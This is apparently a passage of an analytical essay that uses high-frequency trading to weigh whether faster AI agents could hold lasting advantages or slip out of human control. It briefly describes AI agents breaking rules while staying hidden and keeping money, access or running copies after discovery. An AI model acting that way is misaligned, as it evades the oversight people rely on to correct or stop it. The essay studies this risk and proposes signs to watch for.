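Suppose a new AI model takes six months of thinking and six months of experiments, and each model thinks twice as fast as the one before. Successive models then take 12, 9, 7.5 and 6.75 months, and never less than six. If experiments sped up at the same rate, the times would be 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and any number of generations would fit into two years. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether experiments, computing power and factories can speed up along with the thinking. Breeden leaves open whether models will learn to improve themselves.

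Faster research might also bring less power than people expect. *Superintelligence 8*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objects to the book's assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. His objection also applies to speed, because people or machines still have to carry out a better plan. This is a reason to doubt that the gain in power is automatic, but it doesn't show that the gain would be small.

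A stronger objection is that trading firms lost their leads because rival machines were nearly as fast, whereas an AI system might compete against people. The trading record supports this objection, because people never won back the work they lost on the NYSE floor, even though the firms that replaced them kept changing. Even if no AI company stayed ahead for long, people could still lose control of most fast decisions.

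People can respond by using AI systems of their own or by refusing to compete on speed. Slow traders in London still posted quotes, at prices that allowed for being sniped by faster ones, and a court or a planning office can take its usual time. Refusing works only while being slow does them little harm. Hammond and colleagues expect competition to favour agents that act without waiting for a person, and an office that keeps its old pace may lose its work to a faster one.

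Trading firms also mostly obeyed the law and wanted money. Taxes, fines and competition can take money away, and a firm that fears losing its licence will usually stop when a regulator orders it to. An AI system might pursue something other than money. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, says that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control agents, whether alone or in groups.

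People can lose control of an agent for a while without giving it lasting power, because they may still be able to cut it off. That is easier when they can see what it is doing. Even the spoofers sent their orders through the exchange, which recorded them. An AI system that broke rules to stay hidden would be harder to find and stop.

Some trading firms grew far beyond their original business, which suggests that early gains can pay for expansion. Hudson River is a better example of this than Jane Street.

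The objection is stronger for AI than for trading. High-speed trading firms could put little extra capital to use in their speed trades, whereas an AI company can buy more computers and run more copies of the same system. Hammond and colleagues note that developers can spread the cost of training a model over millions of copies. The owner still has to find useful work for those copies and outbid rivals for the computers.

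### What would tell the two views apart

| What to watch | If the advantage is brief | If it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that get faster agents first | their extra profit fades within months of rivals getting similar agents | they keep it, or use it to enter unrelated businesses |
| Time from plan to result | coding and writing speed up, but approvals, sales and experiments don't | whole projects speed up |
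| Time between generations of AI models | it shortens and then levels off | it keeps shortening |
| Deliberate delays and human approval | organisations keep them at little cost | organisations drop them because slower ones lose business |
| Agents that break rules | people cut them off before they gain anything they can keep | they still have money, access or working copies after people discover them |

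The rows can support different conclusions. If profits fade quickly but organisations also stop requiring human approval, each company's lead is brief, but machines as a class still gain power.

The Bank of England, Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements are already experimenting with simulated markets to see which features of AI agents lead them to herd. Those experiments should help predict crashes. Finding out who keeps the gains will require companies to report income from faster agents separately in their accounts. Trading firms have seldom done this for income from speed.
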